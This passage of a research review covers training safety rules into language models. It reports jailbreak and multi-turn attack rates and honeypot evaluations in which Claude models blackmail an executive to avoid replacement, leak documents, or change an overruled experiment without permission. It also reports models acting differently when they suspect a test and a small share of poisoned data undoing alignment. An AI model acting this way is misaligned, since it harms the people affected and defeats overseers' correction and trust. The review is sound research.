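Moving the defence into the weights brought little consistent advantage against simple attacks in short conversations. Four types of attack succeeded 24% to 56% of the time against the undefended model. The safety prompt cut each rate by 20 to 24 percentage points. The adapters did about as well against three of the attack types and much better against the other.

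The adapters' advantage over the safety prompt was larger when the attacker could adapt. When the attacker was another model that revised its requests after seeing the replies, the prompt reduced the success rate from 44% to 26%, and the adapters reduced it to 5% or less. Attacks spread over many turns succeeded at least 95% of the time on the undefended model. The prompt lowered this rate by 3 to 5 percentage points and the adapters by 16 to 48, so these attacks usually succeeded even with an adapter.

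Lowet and Kurzeja also tested the model as an email agent that could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid replacement. The original model leaked in 39% of trials, and the adapters nearly eliminated the leaks. Some of the improvement may have come from the model getting worse at using its tools, because a leak counted only if the model used them to carry it out. The steer trained on control documents with no ethical content also reduced leaks by 19 to 28 percentage points, and it lowered accuracy on a tool-use test by 33 points.

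Fu and colleagues got more uneven results when they tested five distilled models against four types of attack. On-policy training gave a lower average attack success rate than ThinkSafe in 13 of the 20 comparisons. It did best against attacks aimed at the start of the reply, none of which succeeded on two of the models. This fits their finding that the prompted teacher differs from the original model most within the first ten tokens, where the model commits to refusing or helping, and that on-policy training closes more of that gap than training on saved answers does. Against an attacker that adapted to the replies, however, on-policy training did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

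Average success rates can also make a model look safer than it is, because a persistent attacker needs only one attempt to work. One type of attack succeeded only 0.7% of the time on the on-policy version of Qwen3-8B, but at least one attempt worked for 61.6% of the 159 harmful behaviours tested. With ThinkSafe, that share was 90.6%.

### Robustness against length

A prompted rule can also fail without a clever attack when a long text separates it from the request. Prompted personas fade this way, and Lowet and Kurzeja found that safety prompts do too. They inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and a harmful request that used one of the simple attacks. As the padding grew, the prompt became less effective, until the prompted model did worse than the same model with the padding but no prompt. The adapters remained effective at every length.

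A much cruder defence, a fixed vector that pushes the model towards refusing at every token, did the same. This suggests that where a defence acts matters more here than its content, which is encouraging for context distillation because a distilled rule also acts at every token.

Fading attention to the prompt would explain why the prompt stops helping, but not why the prompted model ends up worse than the unprompted one. One possible reason is that both prompts also discourage needless refusals. The short one tells the model to help with legitimate requests "fully, directly, and without hedging". If the model kept following that part after it stopped following the rest, the prompt would do harm. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test this.

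Trained-in safety can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models' replies were almost always safe in the opening turns, but only about 45% of the time by turn 11. After 30 to 40 turns, the simulated user's messages became safer, but the assistant's replies did not recover. The assistant's earlier concessions were still in the context and may have made further concessions more likely.

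Long text can also hide a harmful request. *LongGuard* (2026) tested guard models, which are classifiers trained to flag unsafe text. As the text grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe content they caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points. The guards caught up to 42 points more when the added text repeated the unsafe passage than when it was harmless, so dilution caused most of the drop. Putting a safety rule in the weights keeps the rule from weakening as the text grows, but it doesn't help a model notice one harmful sentence in a long document.

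A high refusal rate in long contexts is not good evidence that a model is still following a rule. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that AI agents' refusal rates shifted unpredictably as the context grew, and rose sharply for some models. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered these refusals.

### Keeping the rules as text

Developers can also leave the instructions in the prompt and train the model to follow them better. Meta did this for Llama 2-Chat with Ghost Attention, a relative of context distillation that trains a model to keep following an instruction given only at the start of a conversation. Meta tested recall of assigned hobbies and identities, but didn't run this test with safety rules. Without the training, the model recalled the assigned details 10% of the time by the fourth turn and never by the sixth. With it, the model recalled them every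 time for 20 turns.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* that training a model on reasoning that cites safety rules makes it associate the rules with refusing. On Qwen3-8B, they compared a one-sentence safety reminder in the prompt with training on STAR-1, a dataset of such reasoning. The reminder raised the share of safe answers from 69% to 84%, with 13% false refusals. Training on STAR-1 reached 91% with 19% false refusals. When the researchers mixed in harmless examples, training reached 85% with 15% false refusals, about the same as the reminder.

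They then trained the model to decide when to look up rules in a separate safety document. It gave safe answers 99% of the time, with a false-refusal rate of 4%, slightly lower than before any safety training. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the classifier that judged the answers had also supplied rewards during training, and the harmless training requests came from the same collection as the false-refusal test on which the model improved most. But the method keeps the rules in a document that a developer can read and edit.

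## Anthropic's ethical-reasoning prompts, removed before training (2026)

A model that works as an agent, reading email and using tools by itself, can cause harm that nobody asked for, while a refusal rule covers only harm that a user requests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic trained its Claude models out of this behaviour. In one set of experiments, they added a prompt about ethics, collected the model's answers, and removed the prompt before training on those answers. They call this "system prompt injection", but it is context distillation. The prompts come much closer to stating a goal than most of those in earlier work.

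### The agentic misalignment evaluation

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* introduced the evaluation that these experiments build on in 2025. In its best-known scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. The system prompt gives Alex the goal of serving American interests. The model learns from the emails that the company now prefers a global outlook and will replace Alex that day with a system that shares the new aim. It also learns that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The model can email anyone without approval.

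The researchers wrote the emails to rule out honest alternatives, implying that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody can reach the chief executive in time. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Other scenarios let the model leak defence blueprints to a rival company, or cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they bait the model with an opportunity to misbehave.

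Anthropic acknowledges that these scenarios are contrived. Each one forces the model to choose between failure and harm, and puts the compromising facts close together, which may prompt the model to use them. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real deployments when it published the results.

### Training on good behaviour alone

Kutasov and colleagues measured misalignment as an average over three kinds of honeypot: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. (This average covers a different mix of scenarios from the 79% figure.)

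Anthropic first had Claude write tens of thousands of new honeypots in which an AI with a strong goal could, for example, sabotage a competing AI. Sonnet 4 responded to them, and a second model discarded every transcript in which Sonnet 4 misbehaved. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens, reduced misalignment only to 15%. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's usual training worked even less well.

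This is a surprisingly small gain, since every transcript showed the right decision in a situation much like the test. One possible reason is that filtering a model's own answers changes their distribution very little. Suppose the model behaves well 78% of the time on each training scenario. The divergence between the filtered answers and its usual ones is then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid\text{good})\,\|\,p(y)\big)=\ln\frac{1}{p(\text{good})}=\ln\frac{1}{0.78}\approx 0.25\text{ nats}$$

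for a whole answer. In the dosing example, the prompt changed a single choice between refusing and answering by 1.15 nats. The transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, scenario included, so most of what the student read was text it would have written anyway.

### Adding the ethics prompt

Kutasov and colleagues then had Sonnet 4 respond to the honeypots with extra instructions in its system prompt. They filtered the transcripts as before, removed the extra instructions and trained on the rest. With the best set of instructions, misalignment fell to about 3%. Training on 85 million tokens instead of about 29 million reduced it to about 1%. Some of the datasets differed in size, but the researchers got similar results when they repeated part of the comparison with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset.

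The teacher is Sonnet 4 with the extra instructions, and the student is Sonnet 4 without them, trained on saved text. The procedure differs from plain context distillation in two ways. The filter removes the teacher's lapses, so the student learns from better behavior than the prompted model's own. The student also keeps the rest of the system prompt, including the goal that tempts it to misbehave, so it is trained to pursue an operator's goal within limits that the prompt no longer states.

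Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter post about the same work, describes this step as rewriting the responses to include deliberation about values. The longer account is more specific and includes the prompts in its appendix.

Six of these prompts describe one trait each: deference to humans, transparency, respect for norms, honesty, uncertainty, or speaking up about unjust rules. The most effective prompt, which the researchers call the conglomerate, combines them. It describes a model that is "deeply opposed to deception or deviating from established guidelines and regulations". If the model finds a rule unjust, it should argue loudly for changing it while "ultimately defaulting to humans to make the final decision". The prompt doesn't mention blackmail, sabotage or being shut down.

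Two sample answers show what the prompt changed. Without it, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats declined to sabotage a rival system, but it reasoned mostly about its assigned goals of keeping vessels safe and reducing downtime, and mentioned integrity in a sentence at the end. With the conglomerate prompt, an AI that could have falsified performance data also declined, but it listed its ethical obligations first, including "I am explicitly opposed to deception and must operate transparently within established rules". That line closely follows the hidden instruction, which the researchers removed before training, so the student was learning to describe itself this way without seeing the instruction.

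The appendix also lists a prompt that makes misbehaviour more common, with an instruction to "stop at nothing to achieve your goals". The researchers left this prompt in the input during training and paired it with well-behaved answers, which reduced misalignment by more. The student learns to behave well despite the instruction, so this method differs from distilling a good prompt into the weights.

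### Why the reasons might matter

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on admirable reasoning works better than training on good behaviour alone. "Reasoning" here means the explanation in the visible answer, because they had switched off the model's separate thinking mode. Snell and colleagues did the opposite with their addition scratchpad, deleting the intermediate steps and training on the result.

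If the student writes out its ethical reasoning before it acts, it puts some of the removed prompt's content back into its own context. The rest of its answer can then follow from that reasoning, much as the teacher's answer followed from the prompt. On this account, the weights contain a habit of raising certain considerations, which then guide the action.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found something similar with a much simpler behaviour. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics answers that ended in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. Starting the untrained model's reply with that sentence also made boxing more likely.

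However, they also tried a neutral opening, "This is one question from a larger set of problems," which still raised boxing to 62.5%, and they have no explanation. Other filler sentences gave rates between 21.5% and 62.5%. Stating the reason worked best, but part of the benefit came from something other than the reason's content. Kutasov and colleagues don't describe a comparable control, with answers that contain just as much deliberation but no ethics.

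Control adapters from Lowet and Kurzeja, who adapted Kutasov and colleagues' method of writing the training text, partly fill this gap. In their email-leak test, the adapters trained on constitution-based text cut leaking from 39.3% to between about 0.4% and 3.5%, before any subtraction. Adapters of the same kind trained on text about careful work, with no ethical content, left leaking unchanged or slightly higher, so the reduction in these adapters came from the ethical content.

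Including reasons in the training answers can strengthen bad goals too. de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to argue against its own shutdown. In new situations, this behaviour was strongest when the training answers explained most fully why the model's survival mattered.

### Moving the dilemma to the user

A student trained on honeypot scenarios modelled on the test might have learned only how to behave in stories about rival AIs and imminent shutdowns. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a second dataset, called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

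In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let software take larger defensive actions without human approval. Attackers are exploiting the delay that approval causes, but an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a threshold for acting without approval, because it doesn't know the grid and the decision belongs to several teams. It suggests automating small, reversible actions, keeping human approval for the serious ones, and speeding up approval. No one threatens the AI, and it has no goal of its own to protect.

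Claude produced the dataset in six steps:

1. It divided Claude's constitution into smaller sections.
2. It invented scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem.
3. It drafted the system prompt and the user's message.
4. It reviewed the draft and made it more realistic.
5. It answered, with an added system prompt containing a relevant part of the constitution.
6. A new instance read the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better.

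The researchers trained on the resulting conversations without the constitution text from steps 5 and 6. Here are the results alongside those for the honeypots:

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, answers written with the best added prompt | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
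| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots, and it generalized better. The advice-trained model had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, whereas training on honeypots did not improve that score. This is good evidence about how broadly the training applies, because the student applied what it had learned as an adviser when it had to act for itself.

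The researchers see the same pattern in two released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and it almost never blackmailed. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

The result without step 6 is less encouraging for simple context distillation. The model that wrote those answers had part of the constitution in its prompt, but a student trained on them still misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than before. Adding a prompt had been enough with the honeypots, but that dataset was about ten times larger and resembled the test, and the prompts were different.

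Step 6 is a form of context distillation in which the teacher sees a first draft as well as the constitution. It closely resembles the rewriting stage of Constitutional AI from 2022. A model can presumably apply a principle more thoroughly when revising an answer than when it reads the principle in a system prompt before writing. Kutasov and colleagues report no run without step 5, so the added prompt may contribute little when the rewrite is also used.

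The honeypots don't test whether the student now raises ethical objections to ordinary work. De la Fuente and Conmy checked for this in a model they had trained, with reasons, to care about animal suffering, and it gave normal answers to programming and science questions. Lowet and Kurzeja's adapters, however, made a small model refuse more harmless requests.

### When the AI has another name

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, and much more often when it had a randomly chosen name.

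Anthropic's researchers think that safety training attached good behaviour to the Claude character. When the model is given another name, it may treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continue it based on its pretraining data. It most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction stories, many of which feature AIs that behave badly. This is partly why the researchers also trained it on stories about good AIs and documents about the constitution.

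If this is right, the character's name limits where trained values apply, and developers could easily miss this. Operators often give a model a new name and personality for their own product. A system prompt instruction such as "do not deceive anyone" applies to whatever character the model is playing, and the operator can repeat it for each one, but a trained value is not guaranteed to apply to a new character. The character's name is a feature of the input, like the patient's species in the dosing example, and a student can learn a rule that depends on it.

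The experiment covers one scenario and one model, and that model had not yet learned from the difficult advice. The name "Claude" might also have made Sonnet 4 more suspicious of the scenario. But other evidence also suggests a gap. After training on documents about the constitution, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did.

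Developers may be able to avoid tying values to a name. Lowet and Kurzeja removed every mention of Claude and Anthropic from their training text, which showed unnamed assistants and generic AI characters, and their adapters still worked on Qwen. But they did not vary the AI's name in the test, so we don't know whether the effect would be the same for every character.

### What the prompt would have done if it had stayed

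Kutasov and colleagues don't report how Sonnet 4 behaves on the evaluation with the conglomerate prompt still in place, which would be the natural standard for judging the student. A student that misbehaved 3% of the time would have done better than a prompted model that misbehaved 10% of the time, perhaps because of the filter. But if the prompted model never misbehaved, distillation would have lost some of the prompt's effect.

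Other experiments give a rough idea of what a prompt can do. Anthropic added three rules to Opus 4's system prompt, one of which forbade using personal affairs as leverage. Blackmail fell from 96% to 37%, and document leaking fell from 96% to 75%. However, these rules only prohibited actions, while the conglomerate describes a character. In a separate leaking scenario, with no threat of replacement, the researchers varied the goal in Opus 4's prompt. The model leaked in 57% of runs when its goal was to serve American interests and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. An ethical prompt can therefore be very effective when it replaces the competing goal, but the conglomerate has to work alongside one.

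Lowet and Kurzeja made the closest comparison. With their summary of the constitution in its prompt, Qwen3.5-4B leaked in about 21% of runs, compared with 39% without a prompt and under 4% with the constitution-trained adapters. A short safety prompt made no difference. Training clearly did better than the prompt, but Claude Opus 5 wrote the training text, so the small model was also learning from a much more capable one. The adapters also lowered the small model's tool-use performance by 12 to 24 percentage points, which may account for part of the difference.

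It is also uncertain whether the result would survive further training. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements survived reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The improved models had all trained on constitution documents as well, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distilled answers. De la Fuente and Conmy tested a 32B Qwen model that misbehaved less in agentic scenarios after other researchers fine-tuned it on Claude-written answers. They trained it further on ordinary instructions unrelated to ethics, which at the worst point had undone 88% of the improvement. They ran this experiment only once, but it suggests that developers should repeat safety tests after every later round of training.

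### Whether the models recognised the test

A model that recognises a honeypot may behave well only because it suspects a test. Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide whether its situation was real before acting. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was an evaluation.

Sonnet 4 can't have read about the published scenarios, because its pretraining ended before they appeared. It could still have learned to recognize honeypots from the thousands of synthetic ones. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training on honeypots, or on examples that resemble them, may make a model better at noticing evaluations. That improvement is a serious alternative explanation for the drop from 22% to about 3%. It is less convincing for the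 difficult advice, which contains no bait for the AI, so the advice result is the more valuable of the two.

According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that internal representations of fake or suspicious content grew stronger as it trained Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed such representations, the model less often mentioned being tested and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment evaluation. Yet in the Haiku 4.5 system card, which Willison quotes, Anthropic withheld the full results for an expanded version of the suite because the model so often said it was being tested. Leaving honeypots out of training has not solved the problem. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* cites Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.5 mentions being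 tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 does.

Outside researchers have rerun the published scenarios. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models under five kinds of instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 never blackmailed anyone, even when the system prompt said that all strategies were acceptable. This would be a strong result on the override test, except that Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in all 100 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also had a blackmail rate of 0%, so the result is not specific to Anthropic's method. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found no harmful actions by any of four recent models in two of the scenarios, and suggests that developers' training now covers these scenarios because they have been public for so long.

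New scenarios are more informative. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory as research agents. The agent has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's representations of introspection, and the project lead has overruled the objection. In 100 runs, five Claude models, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, never secretly sabotaged the experiment, but in 39 they blocked or changed it without permission and told the team. They rarely said they suspected a test, though they may have suspected one without saying so. The researchers developed the scenario partly on Opus 4.5, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

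Under Claude's constitution, the model should not deceive the people in charge or undermine their oversight. In this scenario, the models disclosed what they did more reliably than they accepted the decision.

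## Constitutions taught through examples and through documents

The ethics prompts that Anthropic removed before training were a few sentences long. A full constitution is much longer (Claude's is over 35,000 tokens), and only a small part of it applies to any one conversation. Developers have tried two ways of training a model on a document of that size. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, a model reasons about requests with the relevant rules in its prompt, and the developer then trains it on that reasoning with the rules removed. The other way, which Anthropic has used, is to train a model on articles, stories and other texts about the document before training it on example conversations.

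### Deliberative alignment

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method OpenAI developed for o1 and its successors, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The company first trained a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then took requests sorted by type of risk, put the safety rules for each type in the system prompt, and had the model reason and answer. A reward model with access to the same rules filtered the results. OpenAI then deleted the system prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining requests, chains of thought and answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the same reward model scored the model's new answers, again with access to the rules.

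The middle of this procedure is context distillation. In Snell and colleagues' terms, the extractor keeps everything the teacher writes, including the chain of thought. The chain of thought discusses the rules, so some of the prompt's content reaches the student. A dosing model trained this way would learn to write that its policy is to send people to a pharmacist, and then to refuse. OpenAI contrasts this with Constitutional AI, which used its principles to produce training data but never trained the model on their text.

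In a published sample, a user asks o1 for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website. The user encodes the request by shifting each letter 13 places and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the text, recalls a policy against helping people break the law, and concludes that the encoding is a trick. It then refuses. As with Llama 2, the teacher received the rules for the right category, while the student had to work out which rules applied.

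A distilled student copies its teacher's lapses, but in the reinforcement learning stage, a reward model given the rules can penalize those lapses. It can also reward the student for applying an exemption for doctors that no fine-tuning example included, provided that some of the requests in this stage come from doctors.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the leading models of 2024. On public tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better and also refused fewer harmless requests. Most of the safety training described so far improved one at the expense of the other. But unlike GPT-4o, o1 also reasoned before it answered, so the comparison doesn't show how much the distilled rules contributed. OpenAI's announcement gives no results for the same model with the rules left in its prompt.

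Keeping a whole policy in the prompt has practical drawbacks. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) notes that such a prompt is slow to process and that the model may miss the relevant instruction. The paper uses strong reasoning models to teach weaker ones. In its training data, larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers, so distilling a specification also distills the teacher's skill at applying it.

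### Identical examples, different values

Deliberative alignment trains the student on examples of the rules applied to particular requests. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, argue that such examples can fail to establish which objective is intended. Their method, MSM, trains the model on machine-written documents that discuss its specification, after pretraining and before the usual fine-tuning on example conversations.

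The researchers demonstrated the idea with example conversations that expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations.

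The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of why the examples couldn't settle the matter. Let A be the affordability value, U the pro-American value and E the examples:

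$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(U\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(U)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid U)}$$

If both values predict the cheese preferences equally well, the last factor is 1, and more examples of the same kind don't change the odds. Documents change the first factor on the right. Training a neural network isn't exact Bayesian inference, but the Bayesian account explains why a larger set of ambiguous examples wouldn't have helped.

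The same ambiguity affects any goal taught by imitation. A model trained to refuse dosing questions may have learned to protect people from wrong doses, or to protect its developer from lawsuits. Both objectives would lead to the same response to nearly every ordinary request, but might lead to different responses when a user offers to take legal responsibility. Examples that fit both objectives don't determine which one the model learns, and plain context distillation supplies only examples.

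The cheese result itself is weaker than it first looked. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models. They wanted to know whether documents change what a model learns from examples, or simply shift its opinions directly. For a trait score T, they calculated

$$\big[T(\text{both})-T(\text{examples only})\big]-\big[T(\text{documents only})-T(\text{neither})\big]$$

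A positive result means that the documents had more effect when the cheese conversations followed. Of the 12 results, one for each of two values in six models, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Three models were more pro-American after training on the pro-American documents alone than after training on both the documents and the cheese conversations. Baines and colleagues trained each model once and had to reconstruct some of the data. Their results still suggest that documents often shift values directly, but less reliably steer what the examples teach.

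### Fewer harmful actions by agents

Li and colleagues also tested a specification about self-preservation. It explains why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't trust arguments that the end justifies the means, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained models first on documents about this specification, then on short conversations consistent with it. They tested the models with the agentic misalignment evaluation, using scenarios where the model can leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced.

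The comparison group trained on conversations with written-out reasoning but no documents, as in the supervised stage of deliberative alignment. Baines and colleagues later remeasured the released models. The figures are percentages of runs with misaligned behaviour.

| Model | Measured by | Baseline | Examples with reasoning | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Li and colleagues | 68 | 48 | 5 |
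| | Baines and colleagues | 67 | 48 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Li and colleagues | 54 | 14 | 7 |
| | Baines and colleagues | 51 | 14 | 11 |

The effect on Qwen2.5 is large, and it reappeared when Baines and colleagues retrained the model themselves. On Qwen3, most of the improvement came from the examples, and the documents added three to seven percentage points. The comparison leaves out the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's method, so it doesn't show that documents work better than deliberative alignment as OpenAI practised it.

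Training on documents also reduced the number of example conversations needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen2.5, a model trained with the documents matched one trained without them on about 40 times as many conversations. On Qwen3, the factor was about 60 for conversations without reasoning and 10 for conversations with it. These factors don't count the text in the documents. With the most data and written-out reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misalignment with or without documents, so the test was too easy to reveal any remaining difference.

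On both models, training on documents and then on conversations without reasoning worked better than training only on conversations with reasoning. This is useful because developers monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, and training directly on the chain of thought may teach the model to write reasoning that passes monitoring.

The researchers' post reports no results for a model with the specification in its prompt. A prompted Qwen might have behaved as well as the trained one, or much worse. Without that comparison, the experiment shows how to train a model to behave better, but not whether training on the specification affects behavior as strongly and broadly as prompting with it.

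### Rules, reasons and sub-rules

Developers disagree about what a specification should contain. Claude's constitution relies heavily on explanations, in the hope that a model that understands a rule's purpose can handle cases the rule's author didn't foresee. Another view is that values are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, and that more rules would cover more of those situations.

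Li and colleagues compared these approaches by writing three specifications around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third added detailed sub-rules of the same total length. The amount of training text was equal for all three. Both additions reduced misalignment compared with the rules alone.

The difference between reasons and sub-rules was clearest in how often models reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. For example, a model that only has a rule against harming the company could cite it to justify sabotaging an executive's plan. Explaining the rule's purpose makes that interpretation harder to defend.

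These results fit Anthropic's finding that training a model on answers with ethical reasoning works better than training it on good behaviour alone. They don't mean that reasons should replace rules, because every specification tested also contained the rules.

### Anthropic's constitution documents

Kutasov and colleagues applied the document method to Claude's constitution, using Claude to write the documents. Claude first listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided each type into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for scepticism about AI. It then drafted documents of each subtype, referring to the constitution. A new instance rewrote each draft. Finally, the documents were scored for consistency and poor ones were discarded. Some documents were deliberately neutral or critical of the constitution, because some real writing about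 it would be too.

The researchers took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on these documents, then on a small set of ordinary conversations. With a large collection that emphasized stories about well-behaved AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and it was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. Three million tokens of advice conversations had reduced misalignment to about 1%, but that experiment started from the finished Sonnet 4 and used a different mix of scenarios, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

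Most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. One set of about 12,000 showed characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding this set to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content caused the reduction, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

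The researchers also tested whether the format mattered. For each document, Claude wrote a question that a lightly reworded version of the document would answer, and the researchers trained a separate model on these exchanges. The models trained on the documents themselves recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it. Their advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

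Their explanation is that a model acquires most of its knowledge from documents in pretraining, and learns from conversations how an assistant uses that knowledge. If the model trains on conversations where an assistant confidently states facts the model has never encountered, it may learn the facts, or it may learn that assistants make things up. This would also be a reason not to rely on distilled conversations to teach a model a long specification from scratch.

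### Recitation and internalisation

A model could learn to recite its constitution without acting on it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on different mixtures of documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values, and blackmailed less. None of the documents taught the models how to behave in the blackmail scenario, so the researchers concluded that the models had at least partly internalised the content.

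This correlation is suggestive, but the models also differed in how many documents they had trained on. The additional articles could have improved recall and the additional stories could have reduced blackmail, even if the recalled content had no influence on behaviour.

Baines and colleagues found a case where recall and behaviour diverged completely. They invented a world of trading ships in which an AI dispatcher chooses a crew for each voyage. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 8,192 decisions where both policies gave the same answer. When the policies later conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit-trained model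 chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

This experiment resembles the cheese experiment but gave a cleaner result. When the researchers replaced 164 of the decisions with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Its answers in conversation were still correct about the charter's clauses, and they favoured following rules over making profits about as often as before. An evaluator who only interviewed the two models would have concluded that they had the same objective.

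The model was arguably learning correctly when it switched after the 164 decisions, even though they were just 2% of the examples and its values may therefore seem extremely fragile. The other 98% fitted both policies equally well, so in the Bayesian picture they carry no information about which one is right. Every decision that did carry information favoured profit. If a profit-seeking dispatcher were nine times as likely as a charter-following one to make such a choice, two choices would turn odds of 9 to 1 for the charter into odds of 9 to 1 against it.

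Their repeat of the Qwen2.5 experiment is more worrying because the rest of the conversations did follow the specification. Replacing 2% of them with conversations that violated it still raised misalignment from 6% to 31%, and replacing 20% erased the benefit of all the alignment training. The documents did help, since a model trained without them reached 65% misalignment with 2% bad conversations. Qwen3 was much less sensitive and lost the whole benefit only at 80%. Li and colleagues had reported that document-trained models were more robust than this, but according to Baines and colleagues, Li's curve started at about 50% misalignment, which left little room for misalignment to rise.

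### Rules that the examples leave out

A long specification will always contain rules that no example demonstrates. Training a model on documents about all the rules, and on examples of some, is meant to get it to follow the rest too. In the shipping world, the charter had seven clauses that could decide a case, and Baines and colleagues left two of them out of the examples. Adding documents raised the rate at which models followed these two clauses from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both models followed the demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without documents.

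The documents had included worked examples for the missing clauses. When the researchers replaced these with general descriptions of the practice, the improvement shrank. Some of what looks like learning from descriptions may therefore be learning from examples in another format.

Training on examples can even weaken a rule that the examples don't use. In a second experiment, the models trained on documents about an invented programming language, Python 4, and then on programs that used four of its eight special rules. Before training on the programs, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other four rules in 75% of the test problems designed for them. After 1,024 training examples, it followed them in 50%. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 48% to 9%. The models may have learned from the programs that ordinary Python was acceptable wherever the programs used it. With a medical specification,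 training on many conversations about adults could similarly make a model less likely to apply a rule about children, even though it could still state the rule.

### Survival through reinforcement learning

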